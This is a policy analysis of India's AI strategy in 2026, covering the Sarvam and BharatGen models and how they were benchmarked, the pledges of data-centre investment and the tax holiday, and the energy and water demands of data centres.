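The figures governments often publish about AI do not measure dependence. The Ash Center lists several possible meanings of "diffusion", including the number of people with access to AI tools, the number of local businesses building on them, and the share of the economy that uses them. All three could rise even if a country got every model from one American company.

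A better measure would be how quickly essential services could recover if a foreign supplier withdrew. India could test this with a drill. For one day, officials would switch off the foreign model behind a service such as a farmers' helpline and run the service on an open-weight model in an Indian data centre. If most callers still got a good answer, the shared compute would have proved useful as a backup. If the service failed, officials would learn whether they lacked GPUs, a suitable model or staff who knew how to make the switch.

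The government should publish the hours used under the compute scheme, by type of chip and user, not only the hours sanctioned. It could also compare applicants who narrowly won GPU time with those who narrowly missed it. If the winners had released more models and spent less on foreign clouds two years later, the subsidy would probably be the reason. If both groups had done equally well, the government would have paid for work that would have happened anyway.

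For shared data, the useful evidence would be who downloads the datasets and what they contribute in return. For MAITRI, it would be how many GPU-hours researchers in Kenya, Egypt and other partner countries received, and at what price. Gitau says Africa needs 2.5 million GPU-hours each year. If Indian data centres provided even a tenth of that, they would triple what the continent has now.

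## Whether India can build competitive models of its own

Indian developers used cheap GPU time to train language models from scratch and presented them in New Delhi. In the developers' own tests, the models did well in Indian languages for their size. Outside testers found that the largest of them was worse at general knowledge and reasoning than foreign models that anyone could download for free. This gap is the main reason to doubt that India should build its own models.

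### The models shown at the summit

Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up founded in 2023, announced two language models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. BharatGen, a government-funded consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, launched Param2, which has 17 billion parameters. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

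| | Sarvam 30B | Sarvam 105B | Param2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Investors, with subsidised GPU time | Investors, with subsidised GPU time | Indian government |
| Trained from scratch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training text | 16 trillion tokens | 12 trillion tokens | 22 trillion tokens |
| Weights | Open, for any use | Open, for any use | Open, for non-commercial use |

Sarvam trained its models on code, web pages, mathematics, specialist texts and a lot of synthetic data, according to Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*. The multilingual text was mainly in the ten most widely spoken Indian languages. ThePrint reported at the launch that the models worked in 22 Indian languages, but Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B*, the model's documentation, lists only those ten and English.

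BharatGen's *Param2-17B-A2.4B-Thinking* reports that half of Param2's training text is in English and only about 16 per cent is in Indian languages, though the model is meant for 22 Indian languages. Far more text is available in English, and a model can apply some of what it learns in English to other languages.

The government gave BharatGen far more support than Sarvam. MeitY awarded BharatGen 9.9 billion rupees (about $107 million), The Tribune reported. PIB's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026) puts Sarvam's "financial and compute support" at 2.47 billion rupees (about $27 million), but the actual subsidy was probably smaller. Faisal (2026), in *Sarvam Unveils Upgraded 105B AI Model*, puts it at 987 million rupees, 40 per cent of PIB's figure. Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar says the government gave start-ups a 40 per cent discount on GPU time by paying that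 share to the cloud companies, so PIB's figure seems to be the full price of the computing time.

BharatGen's licence is also less open than its publicity suggested. BharatGen said in a press release carried by Analytics Insight that businesses could immediately start building on its models and deploying them. But the licence in the government's listing, BharatGen's *Param2-17B-Thinking* (2026), forbids commercial use, so a start-up can study Param2 but cannot sell a product based on it. BharatGen also warns that the model has had no safety training and is not ready for production.

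Speech models may matter more to people who cannot read or type easily. The main ones were:

| Model | Developer | What it does | Indian languages | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saaras | Sarvam | Turns speech into text | 22 | Apparently not released |
| Bulbul | Sarvam | Turns text into speech | 11 | Apparently not released |
| Shrutam-2 | BharatGen | Turns speech into text | 12 | Downloadable |
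| Sooktam-2 | BharatGen | Turns text into speech | 11, plus Indian English | Downloadable |
| Vachana | Gnani.ai | Group of voice models | Several | Apparently not released |

Saaras can handle telephone audio and speakers who switch between languages mid-sentence, which makes it suitable for a government helpline. The IndiaAI Mission supported all three developers. The official descriptions do not cover the speech models' training data. The term "from scratch" is also harder to apply to these models. Shrutam-2, for example, connects a sound-processing component to an existing language model.

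### Why the developers used mixture of experts

All three language models use a design called mixture of experts. A conventional model uses all its parameters to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of the network into smaller networks, called "experts", and a component called a router selects a few of them for each token. Despite the name, the experts rarely correspond to subjects such as law or medicine.

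Sarvam 105B has 128 experts in each of these layers. For each token, it runs eight of them plus one that is always on, according to *Sarvam 105b*, a specification from the cloud company Vultr. So about 10.3 billion of its 105 billion parameters are active at a time. Param2 runs six of its 64 experts plus two that are always on, using 2.4 billion of its 17 billion parameters.

This saves a great deal of compute, because the compute needed to train and run a model is roughly proportional to its active parameters. BharatGen trained Param2 in 24 days. A conventional 17-billion-parameter model would have taken about seven times as long on the same chips, or nearly six months. BharatGen's energy estimate implies that it used about 512 high-end GPUs, a little over 1 per cent of the number in India's national scheme.

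The design saves much less memory, since the computer has to keep every expert in memory in case the router picks it. Param2 needs at least about 34 gigabytes in a common 16-bit format. Sarvam has compressed a newer version of its large model to 65 gigabytes, so it fits on one 96-gigabyte graphics card. A hospital or district office could run the model on its own premises.

Mixture of experts makes Indian models affordable but gives them no advantage over foreign ones, because leading Chinese and American developers also use it and can spend the savings on larger models and more training.

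### Why Indian scripts cost more to process

Before a model processes a sentence, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed list. Developers usually build the list from the most common strings of letters in their training text. If most of that text is English, common English words get a token each, while the tokenizer breaks many Hindi or Odia words into small fragments.

The sentence "I need to see a doctor today" is "मुझे आज डॉक्टर से मिलना है" (*mujhe aaj doctor se milna hai*) in Hindi. The Hindi version has six words and 21 characters, counting vowel signs separately and leaving out spaces. Computers normally store each of these characters as three bytes, and bytes are the smallest units a tokenizer can fall back on.

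| Sentence | How the tokenizer splits it | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English | One token per word | 7 |
| Hindi | One token per word | 6 |
| Hindi | One token per character | 21 |
| Hindi | One token per byte | 63 |

These cases are simplified, since a real tokenizer usually mixes whole words with fragments. *Can $1.5B Sarvam be India’s Intelligence Infrastructure?*, a profile of the company in the business newsletter Junior VC, estimates that a sentence of 10 tokens in English may take 30 or 40 in an Indian language with an English-first tokenizer. The character-by-character count is three times the English one, which is at the low end of that range.

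Customers usually pay by the token, so the same answer could cost three times as much in Hindi. It would also take longer to produce, which is a nuisance in a phone call, and long documents would sooner reach the limit on how much text the model can handle at once.

Sarvam built a tokenizer for 22 Indian languages in 12 scripts. The company measures its efficiency by "fertility", the average number of tokens per word, and reports the largest gains in Odia, Santali and Manipuri. A foreign model that uses more tokens can still cost less if its maker charges less per token. A team can add fragments of Indian words to a foreign open model's vocabulary, but must then train the model to use them.

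### The developers' own tests

Sarvam designed its own Indian-language test. It started with 110 English questions, of which 50 were general chat and 20 each were on science, mathematics and coding. It translated them into 22 languages and wrote each translation in both the native script and Roman letters, which many Indians use for text messages, producing 4,840 prompts. Google's Gemini 3 compared pairs of answers for fluency, correct language and script, usefulness and length, using reference answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

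Sarvam 105B won 90 per cent of the comparisons on average, and 84 per cent in science, mathematics and coding. The smaller model won 89 per cent on average and 87 per cent in those subjects. One strength of the test is that it includes Roman letters, which reflects how people write. But the questions were originally in English, so they may miss what Indian users most want to know. The judge was a language model, and in the international test led by Singapore such judges often disagreed with human experts in Telugu. A model can also win a comparison with a wrong answer if its rival's is worse.

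BharatGen compared Param2 with foreign open models of a similar size on existing tests, including MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects.

| Model | MMLU in English (%) | MMLU in Hindi (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Param2 | 57.8 | 59.2 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b | 66.4 | 50.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 73.1 | 44.5 |

Both foreign models beat Param2 in English but fell behind it in Hindi, which is good evidence that training on Indian languages helps. The result would probably have been less favourable to Param2 if BharatGen had let the models reason before answering, since the foreign models depend more on reasoning. Param2 also lost to both on Sanskriti, a test of knowledge about Indian culture, scoring 66.5 per cent against 75.1 for OpenAI's model and 74.6 for DeepSeek's.

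Sarvam compared its large model on general tasks with GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese open-weight model of almost the same size, and reported that its own model scored higher on 13 of 14 tests. The exception was SWE-Bench Verified, which measures how well models fix real software faults. Sarvam's model solved 45 per cent of the problems and GLM-4.5-Air solved 57.6 per cent.

### Outside tests

An outside test produced the opposite order. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) reported the two models' scores on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of general ability.

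| Larger open models | Score | Smaller open models | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B | 33 | GLM-4.7-Flash | 30 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 27 | Nemotron Cascade 2 | 28 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 23 | Qwen3 30B | 22 |
| INTELLECT-3 | 22 | Qwen3 32B | 17 |
| **Sarvam 105B** | **18** | **Sarvam 30B** | **12** |

The Indian models activate fewer parameters per token than these rivals, so they use less computation for each word of an answer. Sarvam 105B also beat GLM-4.5-Air on the firm's measure of how well models work as agents, so the two sets of results partly agree. Some of the difference between them may come from Sarvam's choice of tests.

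Artificial Analysis also found that both Sarvam models often answered questions they should have declined for lack of knowledge. For a farmers' helpline this may be a worse fault than a low score in mathematics, because a caller may have no way to check the answer. The index is evidence against Sarvam's general claims, but it does not measure Indian languages, so it is weak evidence of whether a Tamil speaker would prefer Sarvam's models.

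### How Indian models stood in December 2026

Sarvam released new weights for its large model on 22 November. According to Sarvam's own figures, reported in the Taiwanese news article *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行* (葉, 2026), the model's average on eight tests of conversational tasks rose from 42.6 to 73.9, and its score for Indian languages rose from 30.1 to 79.1. The figures show rapid improvement, but the low starting score also suggests that the February model was weaker in Indian languages than its 90 per cent win rate implied.

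The new average is almost identical to the 74.0 of Google's lightweight Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, according to Kanchwala in *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*. Sarvam's blended price for input and output is about $0.15 per million tokens, against $0.85 for Google's model. Sarvam calls its price introductory and guarantees it only until the end of 2026.

Sarvam places the model in the "Flash-Lite" class. The best closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, are far more capable. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind the best closed models. No independent tester seems to have scored Sarvam's new weights. In April, Sarvam's large model was well behind gpt-oss-120B, which was already eight months old. The gap may have narrowed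 since, but India is still clearly behind China.

Sarvam's catalogue supports this judgement. On 16 November it launched Token Factory, a service that runs open-weight models on GPUs in India. Business Standard's *Explained* (2026) lists Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.3 among the models, alongside Sarvam 105B. Faisal reports that six of the eight models are Chinese. Sarvam evidently expects Indian customers to want more than its own model can provide.

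A much larger Indian model may follow. Sarvam raised $234 million in June, including $150 million from the Indian technology company HCLTech, according to CNA's *Indian AI model developer Sarvam raises US$234 million* (2026). Kanchwala's *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* reported that in July the company announced plans to train from scratch a model with more than a trillion parameters. Sarvam does not appear to have released that model yet, nor does BharatGen appear to have released a language model larger than Param2.

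### The pressure to show home-made technology

Sarvam's Token Factory set off an online backlash, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026). Critics said a company with public support for building Indian models should not sell Chinese ones. Kumar replied that Sarvam had bought the GPUs without government help, that many Indian businesses need their data to stay in the country, and that the service did not conflict with training its own models.

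Sarvam had faced a similar complaint in 2025, when it released Sarvam-M, a model adapted from one by the French company Mistral. Business Today (2025) reported that some people welcomed the model but others questioned the need for it. In both cases Sarvam was open about its use of foreign models.

Staff of Galgotias University, near Delhi, were less open at the summit's exhibition, where they presented a Chinese-made robot dog as the university's own work. One university's stall is weak evidence about Indian technology in general. But a university can teach robotics well with a robot it has bought, so the staff would have had no reason to hide its origin if visitors had not expected something Indian. The same expectation can lead a company to train a model from scratch when adapting a foreign one would serve its users better.

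### Build or adapt

Vivek Raghavan, Sarvam's other co-founder, argues that India should build its own models. He warned in November that depending on foreign models could turn India into a "digital colony", according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). During the summit he told Business Today (2026) that foreign companies were in effect "dumping" when they spent billions of dollars on AI and gave it away. He wanted the Indian government to respond and become an early customer for domestic models.

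Free chatbots can take away the customers an Indian start-up needs. This is not dumping in the usual sense of selling more cheaply abroad than at home, because the chatbots are also free in the United States. Government contracts would be a better remedy than restrictions on foreign services, because the public could keep using the free tools. But a company with a guaranteed buyer has less reason to improve, so officials should test its model against an adapted foreign one before awarding a contract.

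Those who prefer to adapt existing models can point to the scores. In April an Indian team could have downloaded gpt-oss-120B, which scored 33 on the general index, and spent its whole budget on Indian text and speech. Sarvam instead spent much of its compute teaching a model mathematics and coding, which free models already did better. Adaptation also gives more control than Raghavan's warning suggests, because a state government could keep running an adapted version of Kimi in its own data centre even if China stopped all cooperation.

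Building a model from scratch does not bring full independence either. Sarvam trained on Nvidia chips with help from Nvidia's engineers and used American models to grade its results. The company accepts that India will have to import chips for perhaps five years or more, according to Business Today's *The Sarvam Moment* (2026).

The better argument for building models in India is that Chinese and American developers could stop releasing their best weights, and an Indian team that had only ever adapted models would struggle to replace them. A developer that chooses all the training data also knows more about what is in its model than a buyer, who cannot easily find a hidden fault or political bias. The subsidy of roughly $11 million to Sarvam is a low price for keeping model-building skills in the country.

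Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, argue that the dispute over Sarvam distracts from a larger policy failure. They would judge India's progress by the depth of its whole AI industry, including companies that run models, rather than by how many developers the government has chosen to support. On this view, Token Factory is a useful part of the industry, whoever trained the models it runs.

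India could settle much of the argument over languages with an experiment. A team would adapt a leading foreign open model using the same Indian text that Sarvam used and a similar amount of compute. Native speakers would then compare its answers with Sarvam's, without knowing which was which. If the adapted model won in Odia and Santali as well as Hindi, skills and insurance would be almost the only reasons left to train from scratch. A win for Sarvam would give the government a much stronger reason to pay for the next model.

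## How much of the promised investment is new and likely to be spent

The investment companies promised in New Delhi was mainly for data centres. Vaishnaw put the expected total at more than $200 billion early in the week and more than $250 billion by Friday. Most of the $200 billion predated the summit. Two Indian conglomerates, Reliance and Adani, promised most of the new money and plan to spend it over seven to ten years.

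### The main pledges

The largest foreign pledges all came before the summit. *India cobbles together $200 billion-plus for data-center investment* (Roy, 2026) lists those by Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), an Indian IT company, also had plans by then, according to TelecomTalk's *Google to Invest USD 10 Billion in Andhra Pradesh*. The last column in each table gives the date of the status information, because some projects may have changed since February.

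| Before the summit | Sum | Period | Purpose | First announced | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $15 billion | Five years | AI hub in Visakhapatnam, Andhra Pradesh | October 2025 | Under construction, first phase due in 2028 (November 2026) |
| Microsoft | $17.5 billion | Four years | Cloud and AI infrastructure | December 2025 | Still committed (February 2026) |
| Amazon | $35 billion | By 2030 | Wider business, including AI | Before the summit | Still committed (February 2026) |
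| TCS | $6–7 billion | Not stated | AI infrastructure | October 2025 | OpenAI signed as a customer (February 2026) |

At the summit, the large sums came from Indian companies, as Nolan reported.

| At the summit | Sum | Period | Purpose | First announced | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance and its telecoms arm, Jio | $110 billion | Seven years | Data centres and AI services | February 2026, but partly planned in 2025 | First 120 megawatts due by the end of 2026 (June 2026) |
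| Adani | $100 billion | By 2035 | Data centres running on renewable power | February 2026 | Plan announced (February 2026) |
| OpenAI with TCS | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI to be first customer of TCS's data-centre unit | February 2026 | Agreement announced (February 2026) |
| Larsen & Toubro with Nvidia | Not stated | Not stated | A large "AI factory" | February 2026 | Venture announced (February 2026) |
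| Blackstone in Neysa | $600 million | One investment | Shares in an Indian AI cloud start-up | February 2026 | Investment announced (February 2026) |

Reliance's $110 billion pledge was not entirely new. By about November 2025, the company was planning a gigawatt-scale data centre at Jamnagar in Gujarat and a matching one in Andhra Pradesh, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. It is unclear how much of the pledge is for those two sites. Microsoft also spoke in New Delhi of investing $50 billion by 2030, but across the Global South rather than in India alone.

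### How the government reached its totals

Two days before the summit, *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (Press Information Bureau, 2026) put data-centre investment already under way at nearly $70 billion, with another $90 billion announced. At the summit, Vaishnaw repeated both figures and said he expected further deals to take the total past $200 billion within two years, according to *India to See Over $200 Billion in AI Investments* (Kariappa, 2026). About 80 per cent of that total was therefore already under way or announced before the summit, and the remaining $40 billion was a forecast. The total also covered hardware, energy and software.

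The larger figure is harder to reconstruct. On 20 February Vaishnaw said the summit had secured more than $250 billion for infrastructure, according to Business Today's *India AI Impact Summit draws $250 billion in infrastructure pledges* (2026). Lokmat Times' *AI Summit has attracted $250 bn investment for infrastructure* (2026) reports about $20 billion more for venture capital and advanced technology. The government does not appear to have published a list of the pledges behind either sum.

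Reliance and Adani together promised $210 billion, which is 84 per cent of Vaishnaw's $250 billion total. Adding their pledges to the earlier $160 billion would give $370 billion, so he cannot have counted both sets of pledges in full. He may have counted mainly the new pledges, or only the early years of those that run for many years.

Any such total can also count the same building several times. Adani is a partner in Google's project, so both companies may include some of the same construction in their totals. TCS has its own investment plan, has OpenAI as a customer, and has an agreement with the chipmaker AMD to install up to 200 megawatts of AI capacity, all of which may involve the same data centres.

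Indian politicians often announce very large investment totals. Chandrababu Naidu, the chief minister of Andhra Pradesh, said in November that his state had attracted proposals worth 32.49 trillion rupees (roughly $350 billion) since June 2024 (Aruna, 2026, *Google Data Centre To Be Inaugurated On August 15, 2028*). His total for one state exceeds Vaishnaw's for the summit, though it covers every industry.

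### What the pledges come to each year

Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion over two years. If the companies spread their spending evenly, Reliance and Adani would together spend about $26 billion a year, or a little over $50 billion in that period. The three big American pledges would add about $29 billion.

| Company | Per year | Over two years | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance | $15.7 billion | $31.4 billion | $78.6 billion |
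| Adani | $10 billion | $20 billion | $50 billion |
| Google | $3 billion | $6 billion | $15 billion |
| Microsoft | $4.4 billion | $8.8 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Amazon | $7 billion | $14 billion | $35 billion |
| **Total** | **$40.1 billion** | **$80.2 billion** | **$196.1 billion** |

These five companies would therefore need about five years to spend $200 billion, even if they kept every promise. Roy reports that India hoped for the money "over the next few years", which is much more plausible than two years. Spending will probably start below the average, because a company needs land, permits and a power connection before it can install expensive chips.

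Forecasts of capacity also suggest a slower pace. The Press Information Bureau gives India's data-centre capacity as around 1,280 megawatts and cites industry estimates that it will grow four to five times by 2030, which means adding 3.8 to 5.1 gigawatts. Google's project costs $15 billion for roughly one gigawatt, and at that rate the expansion would cost $58 billion to $77 billion. Centres full of the newest AI chips can cost several times as much, so spending $200 billion by 2030 is possible but would require a lot of those chips.

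### Which projects are furthest along

Google's project is the most advanced of the large new ones. Andhra Pradesh laid the foundation stone on 28 April and expanded the site from 480 acres to 601, according to The News Minute. *Google faces backlash against India data centre* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reported that excavators were clearing the land by October. Naidu has promised an opening on 15 August 2028, India's Independence Day. Lawsuits and local opposition could delay the project, but Google has a site, partners and its own services to run there, so it will probably spend most of the money.

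Reliance said in February that it would open more than 120 megawatts of data centre capacity at Jamnagar in the second half of the year, according to Reuters. In June it was still promising 120 megawatts by the end of 2026, according to *Reliance AGM 2026* (Yadav, 2026). At Google's cost per gigawatt, this capacity would cost less than $2 billion, about an eighth of what Reliance would have to spend in an average year to meet its pledge.

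Reliance's next stage looks more secure because it has a customer. In June Meta agreed to lease space in a 168-megawatt data centre that Reliance will build at Jamnagar within two years, according to Reliance Industries' *Reliance and Meta to Develop AI-Enabled Data Centre in Jamnagar, Gujarat* (2026). Most of the remaining investment from Reliance and Adani probably depends on finding similar tenants. If demand for AI falls, either company can build less without breaking a contract, and few people are likely to hold Adani to its 2026 promise by 2035.

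### Why companies build in India

Land and construction labour are cheap in India, which lowers the cost of constructing a data centre, though not of the imported chips inside it. Nearly a billion Indians use the internet, and OpenAI and Anthropic each have more users in India than in any other country except the United States. Those users can get faster responses from a data centre near them.

Some data also have to stay in India. The Reserve Bank, for example, has required companies to store payment data there since 2018. Visakhapatnam also has the advantage of undersea cables, and Google plans new ones to Southeast Asia, Australia and Europe. These would let a company serve foreign customers from India too, and the government designed its new tax holiday for companies that do so.

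### How the tax holiday works

A foreign cloud company that used servers in India risked a dispute with tax officials over whether India could tax some of its profit from customers elsewhere. The 2026 budget removed that risk until 31 March 2047. To qualify, the company must buy its data-centre services from an Indian company, own none of the physical infrastructure, and sell to Indian customers only through an Indian reseller, according to TaxGuru.

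Suppose an American company's Indian subsidiary spends $100 million a year running a data centre and charges its parent $115 million. Under a "safe harbour" rule, Indian officials will accept this 15 per cent margin without detailed checks. The subsidiary pays tax of about 25 per cent on its $15 million profit, or about $3.8 million. If the parent uses those servers to earn $100 million in profit from European customers, India does not tax that profit.

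When the parent sells to Indian customers, the reseller pays Indian tax on its own profit, so how much India collects depends partly on how the two companies divide the income. *Rewiring digital nexus* (Vasudevan, Bhardwaj and Manaktala, 2026) found that several questions about the scheme were still unresolved in May.

Parliament loosened the conditions in August. The government originally had to approve each foreign company and each data centre by name. The amendment dropped both approvals and let Indian companies lease their data centres as well as own them, according to an official explanation on TaxGuru. The New Indian Express' *Amendment to Taxation Act, Payment and Settlement Systems Act get President's assent* (2026) reports that the president had signed it by 18 August.

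### Who gains from it

Foreign cloud companies gain most directly. Indian data-centre operators such as Reliance and Adani also gain, because the law brings them foreign companies as customers. But an "Indian company" can be a foreign group's local subsidiary, as the safe harbour for related companies makes clear. The ownership rule therefore keeps some taxable profit in India but does not ensure that Indians own the data centre.

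Indian cloud companies may be at a disadvantage. An Indian company that sells to European customers from the same building as an American competitor pays Indian tax on its whole profit, while the American company pays no tax in India, though it may owe tax in the United States.

MyInd's *$70 billion data centre push takes centre stage* (2026) reports that finance minister Nirmala Sitharaman defended the tax holiday in March by pointing to its "structural conditionalities". Five months later the government gave up its power to choose who qualified. Prokerala's *Tax amendment bill a positive step for data centre ecosystem* (2026) reports that Nasscom, the technology industry's association, welcomed this change and said the scheme should not become a way to impose wider conditions on investment or sourcing. The change makes the holiday simpler to use but leaves the government with less to bargain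 with.

India loses no tax revenue by exempting a company that would otherwise have stayed away. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon had promised a combined $67.5 billion before the budget introduced the tax holiday, so it was not needed for those announcements. It may still persuade them to build more, or to serve more foreign customers from India.

### How many jobs the money buys

Data centres employ few people for their cost. JKBFSL's *Google's Rs 10,000 crore Hyperscale Data Centre in Vizag* (2025), a note from an Indian brokerage, gives a figure of 5,000 to 6,000 direct jobs for Google's project. According to TelecomTalk, the state government uses a much higher figure from the consultancy Access Partnership and Google's modelling.

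| Estimate for Google's project | Jobs | Investment per job |
|---|---|---|
| Direct jobs | 5,000–6,000 | $2.5–3 million |
| All jobs, lower estimate | 20,000–30,000 | $500,000–750,000 |
| All jobs supported each year, higher estimate | 188,220 | About $80,000 |

The higher estimate includes jobs in construction and at suppliers. It comes with a forecast that the project will add 105 billion rupees a year to the state's economy, or about 560,000 rupees ($6,000) per job. Most of the jobs must therefore be fairly ordinary, and many will end when construction does. The Human Rights Forum, a local campaign group, expects only a few hundred permanent jobs in a typical data centre, according to The South First.

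Andhra Pradesh offered Google's subsidiary incentives of up to 220 billion rupees (about $2.5 billion), to be paid over several years, for an investment of 875 billion, according to The Week's *Google’s Raiden Infotech to get Rs 22 000 cr as incentives* (2025). The maximum is a quarter of the investment, or $400,000 to $500,000 per direct job. If the state collected a tenth of the forecast extra output in taxes, it would need 21 years to recover the full amount. Google's modelling adds another 96 billion rupees of output a year from businesses that become more productive by using its cloud, which would shorten the recovery to 11 years.

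Some of the cost also falls on the people who lived on the site. E. A. S. Sarma, a former head of India's power ministry who campaigns against the project, calculates that small landholders received less than a fifth of their land's market value, according to Arab News' *Local fears mount as construction begins on Google's India AI hub*. The state government says it is also building new homes for former residents. Critics also object to the project's demand for power and water.

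### Who controls the compute

The best argument for hosting the data centres is that Indian hospitals, businesses and developers can use them too. *Google’s $15 billion Vizag AI hub to support local AI services* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that Alexander Smith, who leads Google's infrastructure work in the region, gives the example of Aravind Eye Hospital, which uses AI to detect a form of blindness caused by diabetes. He argues that more local computing would let hundreds of hospitals offer the same test. But screening a photograph takes little computing power, and India already has idle public GPUs. A shortage of cameras, trained staff and money for treatment is more likely to hold the hospitals back.

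Suppliers could bring more lasting skills. The New Indian Express' *Google takes Vizag AI hub beyond digital infrastructure* (2026) reported that Google and the state announced plans on 1 December to assemble AI hardware locally and support small businesses. An Indian company that learned to make cooling systems or server parts for Google could later sell them elsewhere. But these are still plans, and assembly alone would teach much less than design.

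Much of the computing power is for the companies' global businesses, according to their own descriptions. Google's hub will run Search, Maps and YouTube and serve cloud customers. Meta's centre will "serve Meta's global infrastructure", and Reliance will supply the building, electricity, network connections and day-to-day management. Reliance's chairman, Mukesh Ambani, told the summit that India "cannot afford to rent intelligence", according to The Daily Star's *Reliance announces $110b investment at AI summit*. Reliance will earn rent from the Meta deal, but the deal gives Indian developers no right to use the chips.

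Vashisth (2026), writing in the Hindi newspaper Patrika, argues that India is concentrating on hosting other countries' AI instead of building its own. He notes that the central government halved the IndiaAI Mission's budget for 2026–27, to 10 billion rupees. The incentives that Andhra Pradesh offered Google are worth 22 times that budget, though they come from the state government and cover several years.

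Hosting gives India some legal power, because an Indian court can enforce an order more easily against a company with servers in Visakhapatnam than against one whose servers are all in Virginia. But local servers would not have protected Indian users from the US government's order against Anthropic in June, which applied to foreigners wherever the models ran. Andhra Pradesh could have secured a backup by making its incentives conditional on a right to use some of Google's chips in an emergency. Five per cent of a one-gigawatt site's power would run roughly 35,000 GPUs (at about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling), nearly as many as India's whole public scheme had in February.

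## Whether the data-centre expansion fits India's energy and water limits

The data centres that companies promised around the time of the summit need electricity day and night, and many also need water for cooling. India's grid and groundwater are already under strain. A working group under the summit's Planet theme wrote principles and a playbook for building AI infrastructure with fewer resources. Both are voluntary, while India's central and state governments offer companies tax breaks, cheap land and subsidies to build more data centres.

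### What the Planet theme produced

The Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency group, which India led with France, was concerned about access as well as the environment. IndiaAI argued that AI systems needing a lot of energy and water are unviable in much of the Global South, so more efficient ones would help poorer countries take part.

Singh and colleagues report that the group's guiding principles, which more than 20 countries support, promote "resource-conscious" systems and the development of metrics for energy and water efficiency. They describe India's support as an international commitment to a standard. This overstates the commitment, because the principles are voluntary and a government can support developing a metric without applying it to its own data centres.

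The Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency Working Group's second text, *Playbook for Advancing Resilient AI Infrastructure* (2026), is much more detailed. Written by the consultancy Dalberg, it identifies two main constraints. One is a shortage of clean, reliable power. A company can plan and build a large data centre in three years or less, but the transmission lines that bring it wind or solar power can take a decade. The other is location. Companies build near their users and network connections, and 43 per cent of the world's data centres are in areas of high water stress or worse.

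The playbook offers 24 measures, from choosing smaller models to heating nearby buildings with waste heat. It also divides countries into four types.

| Type | Situation | Main advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Energy Accelerators | Capital and skills, but too little clean power | Release grid capacity in phases, and use data centres as guaranteed customers for new clean power |
| AI Scalers | Capital, skills and clean power | Plan data centres and the grid together |
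| Clean Power Players | Clean power, but little capital or skilled labour | Host data centres in return for local benefits |
| AI Foundation Builders | Short of both | Start with efficient AI services and build infrastructure gradually |

India fits the first description best. The playbook suggests that such countries reserve firm power for critical services and consider linking incentives to proven efficiency. It also recommends common but "non-binding" methods for reporting energy and water use. Governments don't have to adopt any of the 24 measures.

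### How data centres use power and water

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. Arup's *Data Centre Futures* explains that air or a liquid carries this heat from the servers to cooling units outside, usually in a closed loop. The loop loses little water, but many operators cool it by evaporating water outside, which uses far more. Dry cooling uses fans and often refrigeration instead, which saves water but takes more electricity, especially in hot weather.

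Engineers use two ratios to compare data centres. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses, so a perfect score is 1. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the amount of water a site uses for each unit of electricity its computing equipment uses.

A data centre running 100 megawatts of computing equipment all year would use 876 million kilowatt-hours for that equipment. At 2.2 litres per kilowatt-hour, the playbook's median for Singapore, evaporative cooling would use about 1.9 billion litres of water. If dry cooling raised the PUE from 1.2 to 1.4, the site would use no water for cooling but would need another 175 million kilowatt-hours. A coal plant that consumes 3 litres per kilowatt-hour would use about 0.5 billion litres to generate that electricity. Dry cooling would still save about 1.4 billion litres overall,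 but it would increase emissions and move some of the water use to another district.

Cooling takes 30 to 40 per cent of the energy data centres use, Das writes in *Cooling water demand in India's data centres to surge 139% by 2030*, an article on a December 2026 white paper. This implies a PUE of at least 1.4 to 1.7. France wants its largest data centres to reach 1.2 by 2030, so Indian operators probably have a lot of room to improve.

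### India's capacity and electricity demand

India's data-centre capacity grew from 0.375 gigawatts in 2020 to about 1.5 gigawatts in 2025. For 2030, CEEW, an Indian research institute on energy and water, forecasts 6.5 gigawatts, and Singh and colleagues forecast 9. A white paper that Das describes, by the Indian research body The Energy and Resources Institute (TERI) and the water technology company Grundfos, forecasts 8 gigawatts for the same year.

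TERI and Grundfos expect India's data centres to use 45 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, about 1.3 times what Indian Railways uses now. That would be nearly 3 per cent of the roughly 1,700 terawatt-hours India currently uses each year. Data centres now account for about 0.5 per cent.

India could probably generate that much extra power, but delivering it to a few places will be harder. A one-gigawatt site would draw two-thirds as much power as all the data centres India had in 2025, and would need its own high-voltage substations. Singh and colleagues warn that without a national plan for grid connections, households could pay for poorly placed upgrades through higher tariffs. India already loses 16.6 per cent of its electricity in transmission and distribution, compared with 6 to 8 per cent worldwide. When the grid fails, data centres switch to diesel generators.

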